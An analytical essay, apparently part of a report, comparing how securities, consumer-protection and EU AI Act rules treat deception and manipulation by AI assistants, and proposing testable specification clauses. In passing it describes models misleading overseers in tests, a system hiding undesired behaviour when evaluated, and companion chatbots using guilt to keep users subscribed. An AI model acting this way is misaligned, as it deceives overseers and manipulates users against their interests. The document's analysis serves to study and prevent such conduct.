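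The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the securities regulator's rules. The majority thought these words described intentional wrongdoing, and defined scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Some wording in the regulator's rule could arguably cover innocent misstatements, but a rule can't go beyond the statute that authorises it. Two of the eight participating justices dissented.

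The Court was interpreting one statute, so the case is weak evidence that carelessness should never count as deception. The Court noted that Congress had required different states of mind for different investor lawsuits. Some required knowing or intentional conduct, others required negligence, and some covered innocent mistakes. Congress had also put procedural limits on the negligence lawsuits, and investors could have avoided those limits by suing under Section 10(b) if negligence had been enough there.

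The US Supreme Court left open whether recklessness could be enough for fraud. *Supreme Court Talks About Recklessness Being Tantamount to Scienter* (Hamilton, 2007) reports that the Court had still not decided in 2007. By then every federal appeals court that had considered the question accepted recklessness, but they disagreed about how reckless a defendant had to be. Many chatbot errors would fall in this unsettled area. A language model that invents a returns policy resembles a reckless speaker, but a court would also ask whether the speaker knew there was no basis for the claim.

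### One wrong date

The Court of Justice reached a very different result in a dispute about a Hungarian cable television bill. In April 2010 a customer of UPC, Mr Szabó, wanted to end his contract on the last day he had paid for. His invoice didn't state the period it covered, so he asked UPC, which answered that it ran from 11 January 2010 to 10 February 2011. The correct end date was 10 January 2011, but somebody had entered a 2 for the month instead of a 1.

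Mr Szabó cancelled effective 10 February. UPC stopped the service on 14 February and then billed him 5,243 forints (about €20) for the unpaid period. He complained to the consumer protection inspectorate that the wrong answer had left him paying two providers for the same period, although he could not receive both services at once. The inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints.

A Budapest court cancelled the fine. It considered the answer an unintentional clerical error by UPC, and thought that an isolated mistake affecting one customer could not be a "practice". It added that Mr Szabó could have found the correct date elsewhere. The case reached Hungary's supreme court, which asked the Court of Justice whether false information given to a single consumer could be a commercial practice. It also asked whether an authority that has shown a practice to be misleading must separately show that the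 trader fell short of professional diligence.

The Advocate General largely agreed with the Budapest court about the word "practice". According to Crowell & Moring's *EU Companies Beware!* (2015), he thought it required conduct either directed at an unspecified group or repeated with more than one consumer. The law firm called the Court's contrary ruling "rather surprising" because his view had often appeared in earlier cases and commentary.

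In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer was enough to count as a misleading commercial practice. The UCPD sets no minimum number of incidents or victims, and if courts added one, a customer would have to find others harmed by the same company. The court called the alleged lack of intention "entirely irrelevant". It also didn't matter that the sum was small or that Mr Szabó could have checked the date, because the directive assumes that consumers know less than traders. The authority did not have to show a lack of professional diligence either.

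The judges gave two reasons for ignoring intention. The first was that Article 11 of the directive lets courts and authorities act without proof of intention or negligence. This is the weaker reason, because the quoted passage is about orders to stop or prevent a practice, while the Hungarian dispute was about a fine. The second was that Article 6 is preventive, since it covers information that is merely "likely" to change a decision. It was therefore enough that UPC had given "objectively erroneous information" that could adversely influence the customer's decision.

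### The same mistake by an AI assistant

Suppose a customer asks the outdoor shop's assistant how long she has to return a jacket. It tells her 60 days, but the shop allows 30. She waits six weeks and loses her refund. Under the reasoning in Mr Szabó's case, the shop could not excuse itself by showing that no other customer received this answer, that nobody meant to mislead her, or that the returns page gave the right period.

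The Court's case did not involve automated replies, so a shop could still argue that the assistant's answer was not a statement by the trader. That argument would be weak if the shop had installed the assistant to answer its customers. The directive covers any representation by a trader that is directly connected with selling or supplying a product, and the Court applied it to after-sales service.

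The ruling helps less with the assistant's original reply about the jacket, in which every sentence was true. UPC had stated a false date, and that error could be found without a survey. An authority would still have to establish that a true reply was likely to deceive the average consumer. The ruling also would not cover every wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot. The answer to the tenant about eviction, for example, may have no direct connection with a sale.

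Because there is no minimum number, though, even rare errors could be a problem for a shop's assistant. If it answers 100,000 questions about returns each month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it gives 100 wrong answers, and each one that is likely to change a customer's decision could be a separate misleading practice. A developer can't rule this out by testing. Even if testers find no errors in 3,000 representative questions, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000.

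The Court allowed for leniency in the penalty. Member states must keep sanctions proportionate, and the judges suggested considering how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did. A developer could do the same by recording every materially wrong answer as a fault, then considering how often the fault occurs and how much harm it does when deciding whether to correct a document, retrain the system or withdraw it.

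### Where intention returns

Intent also matters in American consumer law. It is not one of the three parts of the FTC's test for deception, but the agency uses it as evidence. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. It also quotes a 1966 case in which it refused to treat statements made to deceive buyers as puffery. All three practices rest on the idea that sellers know their customers, so a seller who tried to create a false belief probably expected some of them to accept it and act on it.

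When a seller "knew, or should have known" that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material "because the manufacturer intended the information or omission to have an effect". Intention does not explain the presumption for careless sellers, who should have known the claim was false but may not have intended anything. The presumption may still be a sensible way to make sellers check their claims.

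In other cases the claim itself is about the seller's state of mind. An opinion misleads if the seller doesn't honestly hold it, and bait and switch is deceptive because the seller advertises a product without making a genuine offer to sell it. An investigator can't tell whether an offer is genuine from the advertisement alone, so they have to look at what the seller planned, perhaps by checking its stock or its instructions to sales staff. An AI assistant's instructions might be in its prompt. A prompt telling it to advertise the £250 tent but steer everyone who asked towards the £900 one would be good evidence of bait and switch, even without a theory of the model's intent.

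Under the FTC Act, a company's conduct can be deceptive even if the company doesn't know that it is deceptive and prohibited. But the agency can seek civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules on deceptive practices only if the company had actual knowledge of this, or if the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge.

Under these laws, the defendant's state of mind therefore matters more to the sanction than to whether the conduct is unlawful. This makes sense because an order to stop a misleading practice costs an honest trader relatively little, while a large fine or damages award for an honest mistake can seem unfair. In *Hochfelder*, a damages case, the US Supreme Court likewise left open whether an injunction required scienter. There are exceptions, such as UPC, which the inspectorate fined without proof of intention.

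### Effect or intention in a specification

A developer can write an effect-based clause, such as "give no answer that is likely to leave a reasonable customer with a material false belief". Testers can apply it without deciding whether a language model believes anything, but they need evidence of what customers are likely to believe after reading an answer. The clause also covers innocent errors. If the manufacturer's product sheet wrongly listed the seams as sealed and the assistant repeated this, the assistant would breach the clause even though it could not have known about the error.

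A scienter clause, such as "do not state what you know to be false in order to make a sale", avoids penalising innocent errors. It also helps a developer choose a remedy. If a bad document caused the mistake, the developer can correct the document, but that won't help if the assistant had the right information and misstated it. The clause can also cover lies that nobody believes, if the developer drops fraud law's requirements of reliance and loss. An effect-based clause would miss these lies, which may be an early sign of trouble.

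The difficulty is deciding whose state of mind counts. If it is the developer's, the clause misses deception that nobody planned. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites experiments in which models from 2024 misled their overseers in test scenarios, although, by its account, nobody had trained the models to deceive. The paper proposes classifying research on deceptive AI by what it could enable, whatever the researchers intend, just as laboratories set biosafety levels by what a microbe can do. The proposal concerns research safeguards, but the reason for it applies here too, because a developer's good intentions are weak evidence of what a system will do.

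If the clause concerns the system's own state of mind, testers need observable substitutes for knowledge and purpose. They could ask the assistant in a separate conversation whether the jacket's seams are sealed. If it reliably answers no there but answers yes to customers, missing information does not explain the error. They could then remove the instruction to increase sales and compare the results. If the assistant gave the false answer in 30% of conversations with the instruction and 2% without it, that would be strong evidence that the instruction causes the falsehood, which is most of what a developer needs to know. It would not prove that the model believes or intends anything in the way a salesman does, and a clause that required such proof would be nearly impossible to enforce.

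### Negligence and constructive knowledge

The law also has options between these two designs. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, a chapter of an online business law textbook, divides misrepresentations into fraudulent, negligent and innocent ones. A negligent speaker did not mean to mislead but failed to take reasonable care. Under the related idea of constructive knowledge, the law treats people as knowing what they should have known. The appeals court in *Hochfelder* had used this idea when it held that auditors could be liable for a fraud they would have discovered by fulfilling their duty to inquire.

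Negligence is easy to confuse with intention. Someone who types the wrong month without checking may be careless without meaning any harm, yet the Budapest court found that UPC had met the requirements of professional diligence because it had not meant to mislead Mr Szabó. A developer who wants a negligence clause should therefore specify the care the assistant must take, such as consulting the product sheet before it answers a question about performance.

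Constructive knowledge suits AI assistants well if the developer limits it to particular sources. A clause could treat the assistant as knowing everything in the conversation, the documents supplied to it and the databases it is supposed to search. Without such a limit, a tester could argue that a model trained on much of the internet should have known almost anything. With it, the clauses give different results for the same errors:

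| What the assistant did | Effect-based clause | Negligence clause with listed sources | Scienter clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a manufacturer's false statement that the seams were sealed | Breach | No breach, unless another listed source contradicted it | No breach |
| Invented a 60-day returns period without consulting the policy | Breach | Breach | Unclear, because it resembles recklessness |
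| Had the correct product sheet but left out the unsealed seams | Breach | Breach | Depends on why it left them out |

The FTC considers advertising deceptive if the seller lacks a reasonable basis for it, because most objective claims imply that the seller has grounds for making them. Without those grounds, the buyer has a false impression of the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. This rule covers much of what courts call recklessness, but doesn't require proof that the speaker knew the grounds were missing. A tester could check an AI assistant in a similar way, by seeing whether a document the assistant consulted supports each factual claim it makes. An invented returns period would fail this check even if it happened to match the shop's policy.

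The same approach can apply to the developer. Ernst & Ernst escaped liability partly because the plaintiffs alleged only that it had failed to investigate. A specification that penalised developers only for faults they knew about would give them a reason to test less. A better rule would treat a developer as knowing what a stated programme of testing would have revealed and what customers have already reported. After the first complaint about the 60-day answer, the developer would have to check whether other customers had received it.

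## Manipulation: covert influence, distorted behaviour and harm

A man says goodnight to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. It replies, "Already? You've only been here ten minutes, and you never told me how your sister is." Both remarks are true, but he feels guilty and stays for another hour. The deception tests are hard to apply here because they depend on a false impression, and he may not have one.

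Disclosure can be less effective against manipulation than against deception. A customer who learns that a jacket leaks can decide not to buy it, but a man who knows that software is playing on his guilt may still feel guilty. A law that protects him has to describe the influence itself, without also banning a friend from nagging someone to see a doctor.

The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only when conditions on the technique, the distorted behaviour, the altered decision and the harm are all met. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret each condition.

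### Three kinds of technique

The original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. Mougenot, Deterding and You, writing about the draft, cite critics who found that term too narrow. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The European Commission interprets a subliminal technique as one that influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. The classic example is an image shown in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. The guidelines also list "misdirection", drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. This is a very broad use of "subliminal", since most shop windows direct attention in a similar way. A language course that uses subliminal techniques to speed up learning is not manipulative if it operates openly and the learners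 freely agree to it.

The second kind, purposefully manipulative techniques, are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. One example is background sound that makes users anxious enough to change what they do. The European Commission applies the term even when nobody planned the manipulation and the system learned it from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers approved of it. The category excludes systems that recommend products through a transparent algorithm, using preferences that users can control. It also excludes systems whose manipulative behaviour is merely incidental, provided that the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

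Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The European Commission's examples are a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam and a system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, hides its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The second system deceives its testers rather than its users. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

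The AI Act's exclusion for false statements is more lenient than consumer law, under which UPC was held responsible for giving a single wrong date. Under the Act, a warning that the system makes mistakes can help to exclude its false statements from the ban.

### Objective or effect

The objective may belong to the provider, to the business using the system or to the system itself, which can pursue aims that nobody explicitly programmed. The European Commission distinguishes this objective from the "intended purpose" in the instructions for use, because providers seldom advertise a manipulative aim. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to flash brief visual cues that push people into harmful financial decisions. To prove such an objective, an authority would probably have to look at design documents, training targets or the system's behaviour.

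The EU AI Act's ban can also apply when a system has the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if the provider did not intend it. Suppose a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but it exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise to excess without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and have heart attacks, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant well. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, supports this reading because it does not require an intention to cause significant harm.

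The recital also excludes harm that results from factors outside the system that the provider could neither foresee nor control. In the European Commission's example, a user becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the provider knew nothing about. Because foreseeability and precautions matter, the effect branch resembles negligence more than the UCPD's purely effect-based clause on misleading statements.

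### A decision the person would not have taken

The European Commission interprets an "appreciable" impairment of someone's ability to make an informed decision as a substantial one, beyond a minor influence. It also sets a demanding standard for an informed decision. The person must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour, which few chatbot users know much about.

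Impersonation can meet this condition, because someone who wrongly believes they are talking to their daughter can't make an informed decision about whom to trust. An advertisement that an AI system selects based on a walker's stated interest in tents would normally not meet it, because the walker still knows it is an advertisement and can compare prices.

To determine whether a decision was altered, the guidelines use consumer law's test of whether a change is likely. The well-being chatbot would meet this condition with users who would have rested without its urging, but not with a user who had already decided, before installing the app, to train every day.

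The usual benchmark is the average member of the group the system affects. However, Article 5(1)(a) also covers distorting the behaviour of "a person", so the European Commission allows authorities to consider a specific individual when a system tailors its influence too closely for an average to be useful. This goes further than the UCPD, which uses an average even for vulnerable groups.

### Significant harm

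The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can affect people other than the user. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission looks at its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A chatbot that encourages suicide or sells fraudulent products at great cost to its customers would meet the condition. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually would not, though the assessment may differ for children.

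The guidelines also give an example, retold by the Future of Privacy Forum, of influence too mild to prohibit. A music platform detects its users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressive material. This influences what people listen to, and perhaps how they feel as a result, but significant harm is unlikely.

Scale counts towards significance, but the effects on each individual must still be material and significant. A system that tricked a million people into spending €5 each might therefore fall outside this ban. Consumer law would apply more easily, since the UCPD requires only a changed transactional decision.

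### Where persuasion ends

The Act does not prohibit lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuaders as open about trying to influence people, giving them relevant and accurate information and helping them evaluate it, whereas manipulators usually work covertly, exploit weaknesses and often benefit at the other person's expense. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Personalised advertising is therefore allowed unless it uses one of the prohibited techniques, and compliance with data protection and consumer law is evidence in its favour.

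These criteria settle the easy cases, but much ordinary selling is harder to classify. A perfume advertisement appeals to emotion, provides almost no information and doesn't explain its methods. It isn't covert, though, because everybody knows its purpose is to sell perfume. The criterion of shared benefit is no clearer, since a shop gains from every sale, including those the customer is happy with.

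As a simpler check, a developer could imagine the system explaining its method. Suppose the companion's goodnight message ended, "The company has found that this question keeps people online longer." If the message would then lose most of its effect, it relied on the user not knowing the method. The check misses some cases, because recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Someone with a gambling problem may understand why a game offers unpredictable rewards and still keep playing.

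### Pressure, autonomy and unreasonable advantage

Other laws define improper influence without requiring significant harm. Articles 8 and 9 of the UCPD deal with aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Courts consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, threatening language, and any onerous obstacles the trader imposes on a consumer who wants to end a contract. The pressure can be completely open, as when a salesman refuses to leave a customer's living room until the customer signs.

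California's Consumer Privacy Act defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the act, agreement that a business obtains this way does not count as consent. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) extends a similar idea to deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine autonomy or well-being. Including well-being lets a tester object to a chatbot that a user freely chose and now uses for nine hours a day. It also makes testing harder, because people disagree about what a good life includes.

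In American consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. A practice can be abusive because it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It can also be abusive because the firm takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
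- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests

The provision on reliance is the most interesting one for chatbots. A firm is at fault if a consumer reasonably trusted it to take their side and it used that trust against them, even without a false statement or hidden technique. People who confide in an assistant or ask it for advice often trust it in this way, particularly if the developer has described it as a helper or a friend.

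### The companion and the farewell

Suppose a companion app costs €15 a month. Whenever a user tries to log off, its chatbot replies with something like "I get so sad when you go." If the user opens the cancellation page, the chatbot asks whether it did something wrong. Nobody at the company wrote these lines. The developer trained the chatbot to keep people subscribed, and it learned to say such things because they had that effect.

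Real apps behave in similar ways. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that many companion apps answered farewells with emotionally manipulative tactics. Users stayed longer and wrote more messages, and engagement after the goodbye rose by a factor of up to 14. That figure covers only what people did just after saying goodbye, so it doesn't show how many kept paying for another month.

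| Test | Point that decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Whether significant harm is reasonably likely | No for an unwanted €15, quite possibly for severe dependence |
| UCPD, Articles 8 and 9 | Whether the app uses the attachment to apply pressure | Fairly strong case on the cancellation page, weaker at bedtime |
| California's dark-pattern definition | Whether the replies are part of a "user interface", and whether the user is giving consent under the privacy act | The wording about autonomy fits, but the act is about consent to the use of data |
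| US "abusive" standard | Whether the product is financial | Does not apply, though the provision on reliance would fit if it did |

The technique condition of the AI Act is probably met. The messages exploit users' attachment, and the company could hardly call them incidental, because they result from training the chatbot to increase subscriptions. They may also be deceptive, if users believe that the chatbot is really sad. The harm condition is harder to meet. In a similar example from the European Commission, a companion chatbot uses emotional cues to make users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, but most subscribers who pay for an extra month of this app suffer nothing like that. The same message could therefore be part of a prohibited practice in one app and lawful under this article in another, depending on how many users become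 seriously dependent and what the provider has done about it.

The problem does not arise under the UCPD, because cancelling is a contractual right and a decision about it is transactional. The argument would be about the company's power over the user. The company controls a character that the user is attached to, and that character remembers everything the user has told it and speaks at the moment of cancellation. Salesmen have rarely had that much influence over a customer. In its defence, the company could cite *Compass Banca*, where the Court of Justice found no pressure in framing alone, and point out that the cancel button works. Both points would be stronger if the chatbot had objected only once.

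### What the harm condition leaves out

BEUC argues that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, which limits what Article 5 can do about companion apps. The guidelines do list psychological harm, so the difficulty is more in proving it than in whether it counts. The Commission acknowledges that such harm is harder to measure and may build up slowly. Someone who gradually stops calling their friends, for example, has no dated injury or X-ray to use as evidence. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* calls for a dedicated theory of harm for companion AI, which could help courts if it told them what to look for.

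Political influence may escape too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. If a chatbot covertly steered 2% of its users towards a different candidate, it would damage the election, but it might be impossible to find a voter who was worse off in the guidelines' sense. The guidelines mention wider effects on society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

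### Proving the other decision

An experiment can show how the sad farewell affects users as a group, even though nobody can observe what a particular user would have done without it. In an invented example, the developer gives 10,000 subscribers the sad messages and another 10,000 a plain "Goodnight". After a month, 7,800 of the first group and 7,400 of the second are still paying. A difference that size in groups that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the developer can conclude that the messages kept about 400 people subscribed.

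The experiment can't show which subscribers those 400 were. If the sad messages drove nobody away, about one in 20 of the 7,800 stayed because of them, so any particular subscriber who complained would probably have stayed anyway. Their claim for €15 would fail if the court required proof that the message more likely than not caused them to stay. A regulator, however, can judge the practice by its likely effects on users in general. The objection is therefore strong against individual claims but much weaker against an authority that can obtain the company's own tests. Companies that optimise for subscriptions often run such tests already.

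The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the European Commission accepts that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques at that stage. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer should test sad farewells on volunteers who have agreed to take part rather than on paying subscribers who have not been told, even though volunteers may behave less naturally.

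### Fluent answers that mislead

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that regulators focus too much on whether an AI system's statements are correct. Its list of hallucinations includes faults that a fact-checker could miss, such as flattery, oversimplification and a "consensus illusion", where an answer reflects one view but leaves the reader thinking everyone agrees. The paper attributes some of these faults to training on human ratings, which can reward answers for being comfortable to read.

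They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users trust a system more and check it less as it makes fewer factual errors, so the distortions that remain may do more damage. This is plausible, since people often stop checking a satnav that has proved reliable. But the argument is conceptual, and it would take an experiment to establish whether the harm from extra trust outweighs the benefit of fewer errors.

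Article 5(1)(a) does not exclude these answers, because the European Commission reads it as covering misleading as well as false information. They are more likely to fail its other conditions. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that "experts recommend" a certain pension fund, although experts are divided. She invests €200 a month. Nobody designed the chatbot to deceive her, its provider has published the usual warning about mistakes, and it may take 20 years to find out whether she lost anything. The FTC's deception test would cover the answer more easily, provided somebody was selling her something.

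### The case for a narrow ban

The European Commission argues for reading the ban narrowly because prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. If the same penalty applied to any message that slightly impaired somebody's judgement, cautious companies would probably remove much of the harmless warmth from their products, including chatbots that comfort people in distress.

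A ban also removes a practice entirely, whereas an authority applying the UCPD can weigh each case and choose a modest sanction, as the Hungarian inspectorate did when it fined UPC 25,000 forints. It makes sense to reserve bans for serious harm and leave ordinary sales pressure to consumer law.

This defence is convincing where another law covers what the ban leaves out. One often does when money changes hands, but the UCPD requires a connection with a sale, so the defence is much weaker for a free chatbot that wears down a user's friendships or influences their vote. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission considers the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs already covered by Article 5, and the rest potentially covered by other EU laws. It plans to monitor these practices and AI companions closely. The consultation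 behind the report drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional prohibitions.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine, order or formal investigation under Article 5(1)(a) appears to be on the public record, although a national case could have escaped notice. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only since 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities, which they should have finished doing in August 2025. The member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, mainly because they had almost no practical experience of it.

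Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the rules on prohibited practices and general-purpose models. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and requiring corrective measures. Until August the Commission had to rely on other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation under another EU digital law as part of its scrutiny of generative AI.

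Four months without a known case is weak evidence that companies comply, or that the conditions are too strict to use. But it leaves a developer who copies the wording of Article 5(1)(a) with the Commission's examples and no decisions to show how it applies, whereas the FTC's test for deception has decades of decisions.

### Writing the requirement without the fine

The main reason for the harm condition is that breaking the law can lead to a fine of 7% of turnover, which doesn't apply to a specification. A developer who finds that sad farewells keep people subscribed can remove them without waiting for anyone to become seriously ill. The severity of harm is still useful for deciding which faults to fix first.

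For the companion, a rule would cover the most predictable situation: "When a user wants to log off or cancel, do not appeal to guilt or to your own feelings. You may once mention a practical consequence, such as the loss of saved conversations." A tester can check a transcript against this rule. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* points out that a companion can offer emotional support without claiming to share the user's feelings, so the rule shouldn't make the product useless.

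The rule would miss the question about the man's sister, which mentions no feelings and might be what a good friend would ask. For such replies, the developer needs a standard closer to California's, such as "do not use attachment or habit to keep people in a conversation they want to leave", and some evidence of what people wanted. The simplest way to get that evidence is to ask volunteers the next morning whether they stayed longer than they had meant to and, if so, whether they are glad they did. If most are glad, the question about the sister was probably welcome, but if many regret staying, the developer has found a problem that fact-checking would not reveal.

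## How guidance, lists, orders and court rulings give the standards content

A tester applying the standard "Do not use attachment or habit to keep people in a conversation they want to leave" will soon ask whether one question about a departing user's sister breaks it. Lawyers have the same trouble with "likely to mislead" and "materially distort". They look at how agencies and courts have treated similar cases, because studying the words more closely rarely settles the question. They find the answers in guidance, settlements, rulings and lists of banned practices, which differ in how much detail they add and whom they bind.

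### What "eco-friendly" means

Suppose the outdoor shop's assistant calls a jacket "eco-friendly". Under the FTC's general test, the claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A tester can't do much with this test, because it isn't clear what consumers would take "eco-friendly" to mean. The FTC's guidance on environmental marketing, the Green Guides, clarifies this in stages.

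In the 2012 version, the agency starts by interpreting the phrase. Consumers are likely to think that the product has far-reaching environmental benefits, and some may think it does no harm at all. Hardly any seller could prove either, so the FTC advises against using the phrase without a qualification. It then gives a version that sellers can use. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if four conditions hold:

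- The words about recycled materials are clear and prominent.
- The whole product, apart from minor parts, is made of them.
- Using them makes the product better for the environment overall.
- Nothing else in the advertisement implies a different false claim.

In another example, a seller calls its packaging "greener" than before, but the only improvement is that it weighs 15% less. The claim misleads because buyers will assume that the packaging has improved in other ways too. Stating the weight reduction next to the claim would normally solve the problem.

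The FTC sets numerical thresholds for a few terms. Sellers can call an item "recyclable" without qualification if at least 60% of the consumers or communities where they sell it have access to recycling facilities for it. They should call an item that people normally throw in the rubbish "degradable" only if it decomposes completely within a year.

A tester with the data could apply the 60% figure in minutes. Applying the examples takes more thought and some judgement. If recycled fabric wears out twice as fast, someone still has to decide whether the jacket is better for the environment overall. Two testers might disagree about that, but they would know it was the point in dispute.

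The Green Guides are not legislation, so if a seller ignores them, the FTC still has to prove that the claim was deceptive under Section 5. Sellers pay attention to the guides anyway because the agency that might sue them has explained how it will interpret their claims.

The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD is similar. It collects court rulings and examples from national authorities, and advises traders to make environmental claims specific and to have evidence for them. It doesn't bind courts either, and it is a less reliable guide to who will be sued, because national authorities, not the Commission, enforce the directive, and they may disagree with the guidance.

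### Settlements that lawyers read like precedents

A consent order comes from an actual dispute, whereas guidance describes cases that an agency has imagined or summarised. The FTC investigates a company, writes a complaint saying what the company did and why the agency considers it unlawful, and negotiates a settlement. The company usually admits nothing but accepts binding duties, often for 20 years, and can face civil penalties if it breaks them.

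Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that the FTC's privacy settlements had come to function like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. The FTC had policed companies' privacy practices since the late 1990s, but it settled nearly every case, so there were hardly any court decisions. Companies and their lawyers studied the settlements instead, comparing each complaint with earlier ones much as they would compare judgments.

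Studying the FTC's past settlements is a sensible way to predict what the agency will do, but they are much weaker evidence of what the law requires, because no judge has tested the allegations. A company may settle a case it would have won because a trial would cost more than the settlement or keep the story in the news. The settlement order binds only the company that signed it, and new commissioners may see the next case differently.

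A developer who borrows from a settlement should also distinguish the complaint from the order. Suppose the FTC accuses a clothing company of calling its jackets "eco-friendly" without evidence, and the company agrees to stop and to keep records of its environmental tests for five years. The complaint suggests that the unsupported claim was unlawful. The order's record-keeping requirement is a remedy for this company's past conduct, so other clothing companies don't necessarily have to keep the same records.

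### An order to be reasonable

LabMD, a small American company that tested medical samples, refused to settle. Someone in its billing department had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC alleged in a 2013 complaint that LabMD's poor data security was an unfair practice. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint, but the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

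In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but it found that the order did not prohibit any particular act. The order required the company to overhaul its security to meet a standard of reasonableness, with very little detail on how to do so.

The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce its order by telling a court that LabMD had failed to adopt some security measure. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes the measure, and LabMD's expert would testify that it doesn't. The order wouldn't mention the measure, so the judge couldn't punish LabMD for leaving it out. If the judge added it to the order, the same dispute could arise over the next measure, until the court was running the company's data security.

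The ruling concerned only the wording of an order and left the general standards in the FTC Act alone. Courts routinely apply words like "reasonable" when deciding whether past conduct was unlawful. The FTC responded to the ruling by writing more detailed data security orders, which imposed more specific duties.

The two experts are in the same position as testers who grade an AI assistant against a clause such as "give reasonably complete answers about products". The testers can't tell from the clause whether a reply about the jacket had to mention the seams.

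The comparison is limited because the Eleventh Circuit was worried about punishing a company for breaking a duty that nobody had spelled out. A language model isn't owed fair notice, and its developer can rewrite the specification every week. The developer can therefore keep a vague clause as a source of more specific ones, but using that clause alone to decide whether a system may be released is much riskier.

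### Lists of banned practices

A blacklist leaves less to argue about in each case because it names the banned practices in advance. The European Union's UCPD, officially *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), has such a list in its annex. The first entry bans traders from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct, and the second bans them from displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. In both cases an official needs only the trader's claim and the records of whoever runs the code or the mark, and doesn't have to imagine an average consumer or find out whether the claim affected a sale.

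These entries are easy to apply because each combines an act that anyone can recognise with a fact that someone can look up. An entry is harder to apply if it includes a word of degree, such as "persistent", or depends on the trader's purpose. The authority still does not have to prove an effect on consumers, but officials can disagree about whether the entry applies.

EU law on environmental claims has moved from guidance to a blacklist. The European Commission (2022) proposed amending the UCPD, and the resulting directive added several entries on green claims to the blacklist. According to the National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*, these have in principle applied since September 2026. One bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. For the shop's jacket, the tester now checks whether it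 meets a recognised scheme, such as the EU Ecolabel, instead of what customers understand by "eco-friendly".

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to go much further in this direction with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its explanatory memorandum describes two parts. The first would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and so remove the need for 27 national versions. The second would add new rules for digital markets.

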